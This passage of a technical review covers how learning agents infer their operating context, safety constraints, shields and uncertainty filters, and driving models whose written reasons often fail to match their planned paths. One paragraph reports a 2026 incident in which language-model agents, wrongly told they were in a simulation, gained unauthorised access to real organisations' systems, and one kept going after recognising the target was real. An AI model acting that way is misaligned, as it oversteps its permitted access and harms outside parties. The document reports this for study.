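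However, the racing experiments do not establish that inferred context is better than true context, because the policy with true context received no history. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the history may have supplied useful information that a single observation leaves out. Another difference is that the policy received its context values without the encoder that SPARC's expert uses.

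On Grand Valley, the policy with observations and history finished fewer laps than the one with observations alone, but history may still help when combined with the true context. A fair test would compare SPARC with a policy given both history and the true context. The researchers could also run SPARC's own expert, which has the true context and the encoder, on the held-out cars. Neither result appears in the paper.

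### Learning only the context that the behaviour needs

Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC both need the true context values during training. Some other methods only need to know which experiences came from the same context. In these methods, an encoder usually takes a set of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It learns to turn them into a code that helps another network predict what happens next. Engineers then freeze the encoder and train a policy that uses the code.

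Ndir and colleagues argue that this code contains too much, because a policy that will not change after deployment needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour. They therefore trained the encoder and the policy together, adjusting the encoder according to how well the policy performed. As the policy improves, the code can change to represent whatever now affects the policy's choices.

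They compared this joint training with training the encoder separately for prediction. In the table, 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of an agent trained only in the normal context.

| Task | Inside the range, joint | Inside, separate | Beyond the range, joint | Beyond, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
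| Driving up a hill | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Walking on four legs | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Joint training did better in three tasks, most clearly with the pendulum inside the trained range. Beyond that range, where some pendulums were more than six times as long as any in training, neither method did better than random. In the hill task, joint training earned about five times as much reward during training but did much worse in the tests. A code tailored to one behaviour may be less useful when new conditions require a different one.

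The researchers also checked whether a separate model could recover the true context from the code. For the four-legged robot, the mean squared error of the predicted body mass was 1,108 with joint training and 1,222 with separate training. They take the lower error as evidence that the joint code captures the context better. But always guessing the average of the tested masses would give an error of about 990, so neither code seems to reveal the mass. The robot still walked well, perhaps because walking did not require an estimate of its mass. Good performance in new contexts is therefore weak evidence that an agent has identified them.

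During training, the encoder could also draw on transitions from any earlier episode in the same context, but in a test, as after deployment, it starts with none and has only those from the current episode.

### Inferring context inside a world model

The version of Dreamer with built-in context, described earlier, received the true values. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, let Dreamer infer them instead. Dreamer already has a memory, but that memory must also keep track of moving objects and cope with noise. The researchers added an encoder whose only task is to summarise the context from a short window of observations and actions. It learns by minimising

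‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, z)‖²

Here o is an observation, a is an action, z is the context code, and f predicts the next observation. If gravity is stronger than usual, a prediction that doesn't account for it will be wrong, so the encoder learns to put information about gravity into z. In the versions that worked best, Dreamer receives z together with each real observation.

One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup, with varying gravity and string length. Beyond the trained range, agents scored 0.37 when they inferred the context, 0.28 with the better of two methods that supplied the true context, and about 0.20 with no context. With camera images, the scores were 0.27, 0.24 and 0.14 respectively. Inferring the context worked best, but 0.37 is still poor compared with the score of about 0.95 that agents reached inside the trained range.

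In a walking task with varying gravity and motor strength, inferred context scored 0.78 outside the training range, compared with 0.75 for the better method with true context. With camera images, true context scored higher, at 0.78 to 0.76. It also scored higher in several tests that combined one familiar value with one unfamiliar one. Different versions of the encoder did best in the ball and walking tasks, so part of the advantage of inferred context may come from choosing the better version after the tests.

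Röder and colleagues changed one of the code's eight numbers to find out what the code contained, then had the model predict how the ball would swing. The predicted ball swung faster, as if on a shorter string and under stronger gravity. This is good evidence that the code affects the model's predictions in a physically sensible way, but it also shows that the number does not represent gravity alone.

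The physics of a pendulum makes this mixture unsurprising. For small swings, the time for one full swing is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string. Halving the string has the same effect on T as doubling gravity. An agent that measures only the timing cannot tell the two apart, however long it watches. It would also have to observe something else, such as how far the ball hangs below the cup.

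### Legged robots in 2026

So far, most evidence from real machines comes from robots that can fall without hurting anyone. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) changed the body of a 15.7 kg four-legged robot by restricting the joints of one front leg to part of their normal range or by placing a load on the robot's back. A history network estimated the new joint limits and mass from the last 0.4 seconds, and the walking policy received these estimates.

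The table gives success rates over ten trials per condition. The comparison policy always received the description of a normal robot.

| Change to the robot | Normal description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg joints limited to 10% of their range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The improvement is large, but the robot still failed in half the trials with the heavier load and in most with the nearly rigid leg. All these changes were within the ranges simulated in training, so the tests measure transfer from simulation to a real robot more than extrapolation beyond those ranges.

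The comparison policy was also at a disadvantage because it received a false context. On the real robot, a policy trained on the same range of bodies but given no description would have been a fairer comparison. In simulation, the researchers did test a policy that chose actions directly from the history, and it generally did worse than those with estimates. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they found that estimated physical values worked well. They chose these for the real robot partly because engineers can read them and notice when the robot has estimated its load wrongly.

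### The context must leave a trace

A history network can recover only what has affected the history. If a car has only braked gently, no network can tell from its history whether the road is icy or dry. The agent can brake hard to test the road, but the test has its own risks.

Röder and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a short window can contain nearly all the available information about a context. One assumption is that the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce different histories. Another is that the influence of past events fades quickly. They note that the first assumption may fail when rewards are rare, and that the proof does not cover how well the agent then acts.

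The agent also needs time to collect measurements. A walking robot collects 50 in half a second, but a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes needs more than four hours, and a dose given at the start of that period may already have done harm. Other contexts give no sign until the harm is done, such as a drug allergy in a patient who has never received the drug.

Different causes can also have the same effect. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, give the example of a heavier load and higher friction, both of which make a robot harder to accelerate. They criticise Rapid Motor Adaptation for training its history network to match codes based on the causes, because these codes may be far apart even when the effects are almost the same. Their method groups histories by the dynamics that produced them, without using the physical values as targets, and they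 report better results in simulation.

The danger of such confusion depends on what happens next. A car with 25% more mass and a car whose brakes have lost 20% of their force both slow at 80% of the normal rate, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. Both should start braking earlier. But brakes that are weak because they are hot get weaker with further use, while the extra mass stays the same. On a long descent, the agent therefore needs to treat the two cars differently before it has observed any difference between them.

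### The new case must resemble the training cases

An informative history helps only if the agent can interpret it. The history network must turn an unfamiliar history into a suitable code, and the policy must turn that code into a suitable action, but both learned to do this from the training contexts. *FADA* (2026) points out that a policy with fixed weights can use new information only through the link between context and action that it learned in training. Its method, designed for humanoid robots, therefore uses a few runs in the new conditions to retrain the part that carries out planned movements.

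*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) makes the related criticism that history networks on legged robots learn correlations between histories and contexts, not a model that predicts what an action will do. Its solution is also further training, in a learned simulation of the particular conditions the robot has to face. This can help a robot that has time to collect data, but a car that has just reached the ice doesn't have that time.

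Theoretical guarantees depend on similar assumptions. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) treats inference as forming a belief, P(c|h), the probability of each context given the history. In simulated mazes with new layouts and a walking robot in new winds, its agents earned up to twice the reward of earlier methods. But its proof assumes that the starting states and actions in the test also occurred in the training data. The agent also receives a short record of exploration in each new environment before it begins its task.

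Kumar and colleagues recommended that training should cover the conditions the robot will meet in the real world. Their robot sometimes handled conditions beyond its training, such as the 12 kg load, probably because a heavier load called for more of the same adjustments. New conditions are easiest to handle when they blend or extend the effects of familiar ones. The car with the trailer could stop in time because, in a straight line, the trailer had the same effect as a more slippery road. In a bend, a trailer can push the back of the car sideways, and training on any range of friction values would not prepare an agent for that.

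## Does knowing the context make an agent safe?

Most of the experiments so far measured rewards or completed tasks, such as the laps that Grooten and colleagues counted, and neither measures safety directly.

Knowing the context can also lead an agent to use up its safety margin, as in the trailer example. Suppose a car can see 40 m ahead and earns more reward for driving faster. If it knows the road's friction coefficient is 0.8, it can drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and stop within 40 m with nothing to spare.

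### An average can hide a failure

Researchers usually express safety as a limit on cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost over the T steps of an episode within a limit d:

E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T] ≤ d

When the context varies, this expectation usually averages over contexts too. Suppose an agent crashes every time in one of 100 equally common contexts, for a cost of 1, and has a cost of 0 in the other 99. Its average cost is 0.01, which meets a limit of 0.02.

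A stricter rule applies the limit to each context c separately:

E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T | c] ≤ d for every c

The agent in the example fails this test, but engineers can apply the rule only to contexts they think to try. If they test 20 contexts drawn at random, they have an 82% chance of missing the bad one.

An average score can hide failures in individual conditions. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with loads of up to 3 kg and tested it with loads from 0 to 10 kg. In the first version of the paper, a policy that inferred its context in the same way as Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 0.97 out of 1 with no load, 0.89 with 4 kg, 0.50 with 6 kg and 0.07 with 10 kg. Its average over the six loads tested was just under 0.6, although the robot was almost useless with the heaviest one.

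An agent may also stay within its safety limit during training and exceed it afterwards. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) cites diabetes control, where agents violated safety limits on simulated patients they had not trained on.

### Finding out too late

An agent that has to act to learn its context may learn it too late. A car at 20 m/s could test the road by braking briefly at 2.5 m/s². The tyres grip on dry road but slip on ice, which allows braking at only about 2.0 m/s², and the car can detect the slip.

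On ice, the car needs 102 m to stop. If it tests its brakes 120 m before an obstacle and keeps braking when the tyres slip, it stops with about 18 m to spare. If it makes the same test 60 m away, it learns just as much about the road but hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (46 km/h).

A car that passes the test has learned only that friction is at least about 0.25, and at that value it would still need 80 m to stop. To confirm that the road is dry, it would have to brake almost as hard as dry road allows, which is dangerous with another car close behind. The result also applies only to the stretch of road the car tested, and the ice may begin after the next bend.

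Some contexts, like the drug allergy mentioned earlier, cannot be tested safely. A lorry driver, for example, cannot safely find out whether an old bridge will hold the lorry by driving a little way across. The agent must then get the context from an outside source, such as a weight-limit sign or a medical record, or act as if the worst were true.

### Confidence in the wrong context

An agent can be very sure of its context and still be wrong if the true context is unlike any it trained on. Suppose a car's program considers only two friction values, 0.8 and 0.5, and initially treats them as equally likely. Under full braking, it predicts a deceleration of 7.8 m/s² if friction is 0.8 and 4.9 m/s² if it is 0.5. It assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². The car then brakes fully on ice and measures a deceleration of 1.96 m/s².

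By Bayes' rule, this reading makes a friction of 0.5 about 26 times as likely as 0.8. A second identical reading raises the odds to about 660 to 1. The program then assigns almost all probability to 0.5, so it will start braking 41 m before an obstacle, although stopping takes 102 m.

More data make the program more confident but no more accurate, because the calculation only compares the two values with each other. A separate check of whether either value fits the data would expose the mistake. The average of ten such readings would be almost five standard errors below what a friction of 0.5 predicts.

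People can also give an agent a false context. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which language-model agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that provided the test environment, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that whether an action is harmful can depend on a model's understanding of its situation, and that this understanding was wrong in these tests. The false context does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another reached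 the same conclusion and continued.

### A cautious mode for unfamiliar histories

GRAM adds a check for unfamiliar conditions to a history network. From the last 0.3 seconds of observations and actions, the network produces eight slightly different estimates of the context code. Queeney and colleagues train all the estimates to match the true code, so they agree closely on histories from the trained contexts. On unfamiliar histories they tend to spread apart. If μ is the average estimate and v is the variance of the estimates, the policy receives the code

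z = αμ + (1 − α)z₀, with α = exp(−β max(v − δ, 0))

Here z₀ is a fixed code for a cautious way of walking. The researchers trained the policy to use it while an adversary network learned to push the robot in whichever direction hurt its performance most. They set δ so that α stays at 1 for 90% of the variances recorded in trained contexts, and β so that α falls to 0.01 at a variance that only 1% of them exceed. Halfway between these thresholds, α is already 0.1, so the policy changes to the cautious mode quickly as the variance rises.

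The next table gives average simulation scores from the final version of the paper. All the policies trained on flat, solid ground. "Moderate" changes included a 6 kg load and a 5° slope, and "large" ones included a 9 kg load and a 10° slope.

| Policy | Trained conditions | Moderate changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred context only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Cautious training only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
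| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training without the check | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Two separate policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM combined most of the advantages of inferred context and cautious training. But a policy trained the same way without the check did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from practising against the adversary, not from detecting unfamiliar conditions. The agent in the last row switched from an adaptive policy to a separate cautious one when uncertainty was high, but under large changes it did no better than the policy without a fallback. Engineers who add a detector and a fallback to an existing agent may therefore see no improvement under such changes.

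The differences were larger on a real robot, which had to walk 6 m with a 9 kg load, across a slippery whiteboard, or up a ramp and onto foam, with five trials of each. GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, the cautious policy in 12 and the policy with inferred context in 2. Many of that last policy's failures came when conditions changed during a trial, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam and the policy's history still came from the old surface.

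These results are encouraging, but 15 successes in 15 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The researchers recorded success and time to reach the goal, not falls or damage. The cautious policy, for example, failed because its wide gait left the robot stuck, which may be safe. GRAM offers no formal guarantee, and Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in extreme conditions that the adversary's pushes do not represent well.

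### Limits on the probability of harm

An earlier method, from Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021), uses the inferred context to plan ahead. The agent has a general model of its environment and a second model that uses the context to correct the first one's predictions. The agent infers the context from everything that has happened so far in the current episode.

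Before each action, the agent simulates many possible sequences of actions. It runs each sequence several times, because its predictions are uncertain, and penalises the sequence if at any step the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a limit δ:

Pr(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ

The agent compares action sequences by the average of their worst outcomes, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The penalty for breaking the limit is at least as large as the greatest reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a higher reward cannot make up for a predicted violation. This partly answers Zhao's objection to using penalties for absolute prohibitions. But if every sequence breaks the limit, the agent still has to choose one of them.

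At the start of an episode, the agent has little evidence about its context. Chen and colleagues therefore also require each plan to satisfy the same limit under the general model alone. In their experiments, this extra condition reduced violations, especially early in training. But it protects the agent only as far as the general model is accurate. If that model is based on dry roads, a plan to brake late will satisfy the limit even when the road is icy.

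The researchers tested their method on swinging up a pole whose length and weight changed between episodes, and on a simulated care robot that had to bring medicine to a moving patient without touching them. They report that it was safer than existing methods. The method assumes that engineers can list the unsafe states in advance and that the context stays the same throughout an episode.

A list of unsafe states is only useful if the agent plans far enough ahead. From 20 m/s, a full stop takes about 2.5 seconds on dry road and 10 seconds on ice. A planner that looks five seconds ahead would therefore detect some collisions on ice too late to avoid them.

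A limit at each step also lets risk add up. If the chance of an unsafe state is 1% at every step and the steps are independent, an episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe state. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) lets engineers limit either the total cost or the probability of a violation in changing environments. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the constraints depend on the context and forecasts how the context will change. A forecast could help a car climbing a mountain road as the temperature drops, but it cannot help when changes follow no pattern.

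### Spending a safety budget

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action an agent proposes and replaces or discourages those it predicts to be unsafe. Kwon and colleagues built one for agents that attempt the same task several times and learn about it from a record of their earlier attempts, while their weights stay fixed.

Each episode starts with a cost budget, which shrinks as the agent incurs costs. Several networks estimate the further cost each possible action would lead to, and the shield uses the highest estimate for that action, Q. When Q exceeds the remaining budget, B, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(B−Q), which makes the agent less likely to choose it.

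Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one that stays within the remaining budget of 3 and one with a predicted cost of 5. The shield multiplies the second action's weight by e⁻², or 0.14, which reduces its probability from 50% to 12%. Now suppose the budget is zero and the second action will certainly cause a collision with a cost of 1. The shield multiplies its weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, so the agent still chooses it 27% of the time. The standard version is therefore better suited to small costs that build up than to a single disaster. To prevent disasters, designers could give collisions a much higher cost or use the researchers' stricter version, which rules out over-budget actions whenever an alternative is available.

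Kwon and colleagues added their shield to an existing agent, SCARED, which had already learned to stay within a budget. The table gives the average cost per episode over 100 test tasks. The averages for the point and car robots exclude the earliest episodes.

| Task | What was new in the tests | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Positions of goal and obstacles | 1.66 | 0.87 |
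| Point robot | Positions of goal and obstacles | 4.0 | 2.99 |
| Car robot | Positions of goal and obstacles | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Four-legged robot | Target speed, within the trained range | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Running robot | Target speed, within the trained range | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The shield reduced costs in every task, although it also reduced the running robot's reward by 39%. But in their earliest episodes, the point and car robots had higher costs with the shield than without it. A separate comparison averaged costs over the whole adaptation period and many budgets, and there the shield reduced them by only 2.1% for the point robot and 1.0% for the car. The first attempt often matters most for safety, but for these two robots the shield helped mainly after the agent had learned about its surroundings.

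The researchers' definition of safety permits this because it limits only the average cost across episodes. An agent with a budget of 2 per episode could have a cost of 11 in its first episode and 1 in each of the next nine, and still average exactly 2. The results are also averages, so they do not show how often individual episodes went over budget. Average costs exceeded the budget mostly when the budget was close to zero, as it would have to be for serious injuries.

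A theorem limits how much the margin can shrink in one step. The next margin is at least the chosen action's margin minus two terms, one for errors in the cost estimate and one for errors in predicting the next state. If the chosen action's margin is 0.5 and these terms are 0.2 and 0.1, the next margin is at least 0.2. The theorem assumes that prediction errors stay below a known bound and that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the cost estimate. Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem does not certify the safety of the whole system, partly because the shield can still let an over-budget action through.

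### When the filter's own predictions fail

A safety filter has to predict what an action will do, and those predictions can also fail outside the training distribution. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The world model's training data did not include the car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it produced images in which the car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this model would allow the manoeuvre.

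Their filter also deals with confident errors in unfamiliar conditions, but without a separate context signal. It learns a value V for each state, which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it takes the safest actions from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The filter accepts a proposed action if the value of the predicted next state is above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

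The researchers trained five or ten separate networks to predict the next state and used the disagreement between them, u, to detect unreliable predictions. They treated any u above a threshold ε as a failure, just like a collision. The filter therefore avoids both known dangers and actions whose results the networks cannot predict reliably.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

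| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known dangers and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The full filter halved the failure rate and raised the success rate, but the robot still failed in one trial out of five. The cruder measure, which counts ordinary randomness as well as missing knowledge, reduced failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. In a test with a real robot arm and a Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. There were again fewer failures when the filter took uncertainty into account.

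They chose the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples. Suppose engineers have 100 recorded runs from familiar conditions and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm on a new run in those conditions. They calculate an uncertainty score for each recorded run and set the threshold at the 96th lowest score. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

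This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. A comparable guarantee for unfamiliar conditions would require examples of them. The researchers also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. They caution that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

### Stopping or handing over instead

A simpler option is to have the agent stop or call a person whenever a detector flags unfamiliar conditions. The agent would then not need to know how to act in every new context. How well this works depends on how many false alarms the detector raises and how many dangers it misses.

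Seo and colleagues measured both in a simple car simulation, where they could calculate exactly which states were safe. The training data contained no failures, so the filter had to recognise the dangerous area by its unfamiliarity alone.

| Threshold for uncertainty | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 2% | 57% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 15% | 4% |

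Raising the threshold slightly reduces false alarms from 7% to 2%, but the detector then misses more than half of the dangers. When the detector checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, and not the action that led to it, the filter missed 44% of unsafe states. The model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions, as it did with the car that jumped to safety.

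Even the calibrated threshold would be hard to use on a road. Suppose one check in a thousand involves real danger. Out of 100,000 checks, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 dangers but raise almost 7,000 false alarms, or about 74 for every danger caught. A car that checked once per second and stopped at every alarm would stop about four times a minute. These error rates come from a very simple simulation, so a real car's could be different, but the example shows that the false alarm rate has to be very low when danger is rare.

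An alarm also has to come early enough for the agent to respond safely. A car that detects ice only when its tyres slip may be too close to an obstacle to stop. At freeway speed, stopping in a traffic lane or waiting for help is also dangerous, for the reasons described earlier. Such a car needs a policy that can keep driving safely for at least a few seconds in conditions it has just failed to recognise.

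## Have context-based agents been tried in driving, medicine and trading?

Researchers have built context-based agents for all three sectors but have tested most only in simulators or on past data. Work on driving is the most advanced, with some systems running on public roads under a driver's supervision.

### Estimating grip on the road

A car can take a bend of radius r at a speed of up to √(μgr). On a 50 m bend, that limit is about 71 km/h on dry road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, but only 39 km/h on fresh snow, where μ is 0.24.

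*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a controller that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to adapt a car's safety limits to the conditions. Two controllers without this adaptation kept their speed and slid out of the lane in bends at 50 km/h and above. The adaptive controller slowed before each bend, averaging 44 km/h on snow, and completed the route.

On snow, the failing controllers strayed about 0.05 m from their intended path on average, compared with 0.20 m for the adaptive one. This comparison is misleading because a failed run ended as soon as the car left the lane, so the failing controllers' average covered mostly the easy driving before that point.

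A camera can detect snow before the tyres reach it, but some ice looks like wet road. The car can instead infer grip from how it moves. *AD-MPCC* (2026), a paper on autonomous racing, tested this on a lap where the maximum friction varied from 0.7 to 1.2. The controller that kept updating its tyre model finished the lap, while three controllers with fixed or only partly adapted models crashed on the first slippery stretch. Friction there was 0.75, close to the value used earlier for ordinary dry road, so the test covered a racing car near its limit and did not show how an ordinary car would handle ice.

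An estimator also needs to detect when its data do not fit its model. The car in the last section that considered only two friction values had no such check. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that prevents the estimator from learning from such data. The controller then lowers its estimate of grip smoothly, so that the planner's limits don't tighten abruptly, and replans the route with the new value. In simulation, the car followed its planned path accurately despite large uncertainty about friction. While the estimate is falling, however, the planner may briefly assume more grip than the road provides.

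Unlike the straight-line braking policy from the first section, these controllers use equations of motion supplied by engineers and only have to estimate a few numbers in them. If the equations still hold on ice, the controllers do not need training on ice to calculate the right speed.

### Driving models that write down a reason

Most road situations cannot be described by an equation. For example, a car approaching a traffic break has to work out what the police are doing, and an estimate of road friction does not help with that. Since 2025, several developers have used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into text and a planned path. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, calls its family of these models Alpamayo. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), NVIDIA presents written reasoning as a way to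 drive safely in situations outside a model's training.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how the first version works. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, for example that it should move right to avoid construction barriers. A second network, the action expert, then plans about six seconds of driving as 64 points. NVIDIA trained the system on 80,000 hours of driving, and used 700,000 video segments with written reasons to teach it to write such reasons itself.

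Like an explicit context representation, the text is separate from the other signals and is an input to the part of the system that chooses the path. People can also read it, unlike the numerical codes described earlier. But it usually describes momentary events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and often includes the decision itself. Context, as the term has been used so far, is more lasting, such as an icy road or an officer controlling a junction.

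The action expert could also learn to plan almost entirely from the images and the car's motion, making little use of the reasoning text. This is possible because, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes, the expert reads the model's internal record of all three together.

NVIDIA tested whether written reasons improve driving by comparing Alpamayo-R1 with a model fine-tuned on the same video segments to predict only the path. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's path for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.99 m for the path-only model. Both models then drove in 75 difficult simulated scenarios.

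| Model | Left the drivable area | Close encounters | Distance between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 17% ± 3 | 4% ± 3 | 0.38 km ± 0.04 |
| With written reasons | 11% ± 2 | 3% ± 2 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

The model with reasons left the road less often. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is a difference of about one scenario in 75, well within the margin of error. Counting only close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models drove almost the same distance between events, 0.87 km and 0.86 km.

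The test drives came from regions that NVIDIA had kept out of training, so the places were new, but the conditions may not have been. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the simulator could not show how they would react to an unusual manoeuvre.

### Does the car do what the text says?

In NVIDIA's own tests, rewarding the model only for better reasoning made its planned path less likely to match its written reason. The average grade for its reasoning rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of matching paths fell from 62% before reinforcement learning to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85%.

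Independent tests of the released models were less favourable. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They first changed a model's written reason but not the images, for example by replacing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the path was clear. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

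For Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, changing the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. The text had some influence, but far less than the images. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

A weak reaction to false text can be safe. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should follow the camera. But text that is only weakly linked to the car's actions is a poor safety check, because a supervisor who reads "stopping for pedestrian" cannot assume that the car is about to stop.

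Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in the unaltered text with the side on which the planned path ended.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first data set | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second data set | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but this measure may be unfair to them. The published examples of Alpamayo's output describe nudging left or right around an obstacle, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that these words often referred to turns, which are easier to check. A fairer test would measure movement relative to the lane.

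In a third test, the researchers erased from the scene the object that a model had named as its reason. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text depended on the scene. But the planned path did not always follow the new text.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a related weakness in training. The researchers first taught a model to write reasons, then trained a planner on those reasons. The planner scored well, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed some of the background information that the model also received as text. The planner had relied heavily on that information despite also having the reasons.

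NVIDIA presents Alpamayo mainly as a teacher for smaller models that can run in a car, and describes its newer, 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super in similar terms. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that a faster model may inherit the better driving but not the link between reasons and actions.

A driving model can also score well without writing out its reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, less than 1% of Alpamayo 1's size, scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. The policy differs from the Alpamayo models in many ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does suggest that engineers should compare a large reasoning model with a well-trained small one before attributing the large model's scores to its written reasons.

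### On the road with a driver

Alpamayo has also been tried in traffic. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes a 40-minute ride near San Jose in a Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA's software. The car crept forward at junctions where parked vehicles blocked its view, and inferred where to stop from road markings when trees might hide a sign. The system was Level 2, so a driver had to supervise it throughout. Conventional safety software ran alongside the learned model.

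NVIDIA's representative told Response.jp that the car could drive in cities it had not trained on, but could not yet always drive optimally in completely unfamiliar surroundings. One supervised ride cannot establish a failure rate or show how much the written reasoning contributed, as opposed to the conventional software or the driver. No published field study appears to isolate that contribution either.

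### A few hidden numbers for each patient

Medical researchers began with hidden context. Finale Doshi-Velez and George Konidaris proposed the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, in which a few unobserved numbers, w, describe how one patient differs from another. It is close to a contextual Markov decision process, except that the agent never receives the context and the reward function is the same for everyone. *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues for this approach in medicine because starting afresh with every patient wastes what doctors have learned from others, while one treatment plan for everyone can be risky.

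The original method learned several basic patterns of change and gave each patient a weighted mixture of them. To learn those patterns, it needed every training patient to go through the same states and treatments, which is impossible with real people. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, instead fed w into a neural network together with the patient's state s and the treatment a:

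s′ = T(s, a, w) + ε

Here s′ is the next state and ε is random noise. The same drug can now have different effects depending on the patient and the stage of the illness. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. In a simple navigation task, the estimated uncertainty was three times as large in areas unexplored in the current type of task, even if the network had data from another type there.

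The main medical test used simulated patients with HIV. They differed in 22 physiological values, such as rates of infection and cell death, which the agent could not observe. It saw six blood measurements and chose between two classes of drug, both together or neither. For each new patient, the agent went through these steps:

1. It treated the patient for one complete episode and recorded the results.
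2. It adjusted w until the network's predictions fitted those results, and then adjusted the network slightly.
3. It practised on the resulting model of the patient and learned a treatment policy.

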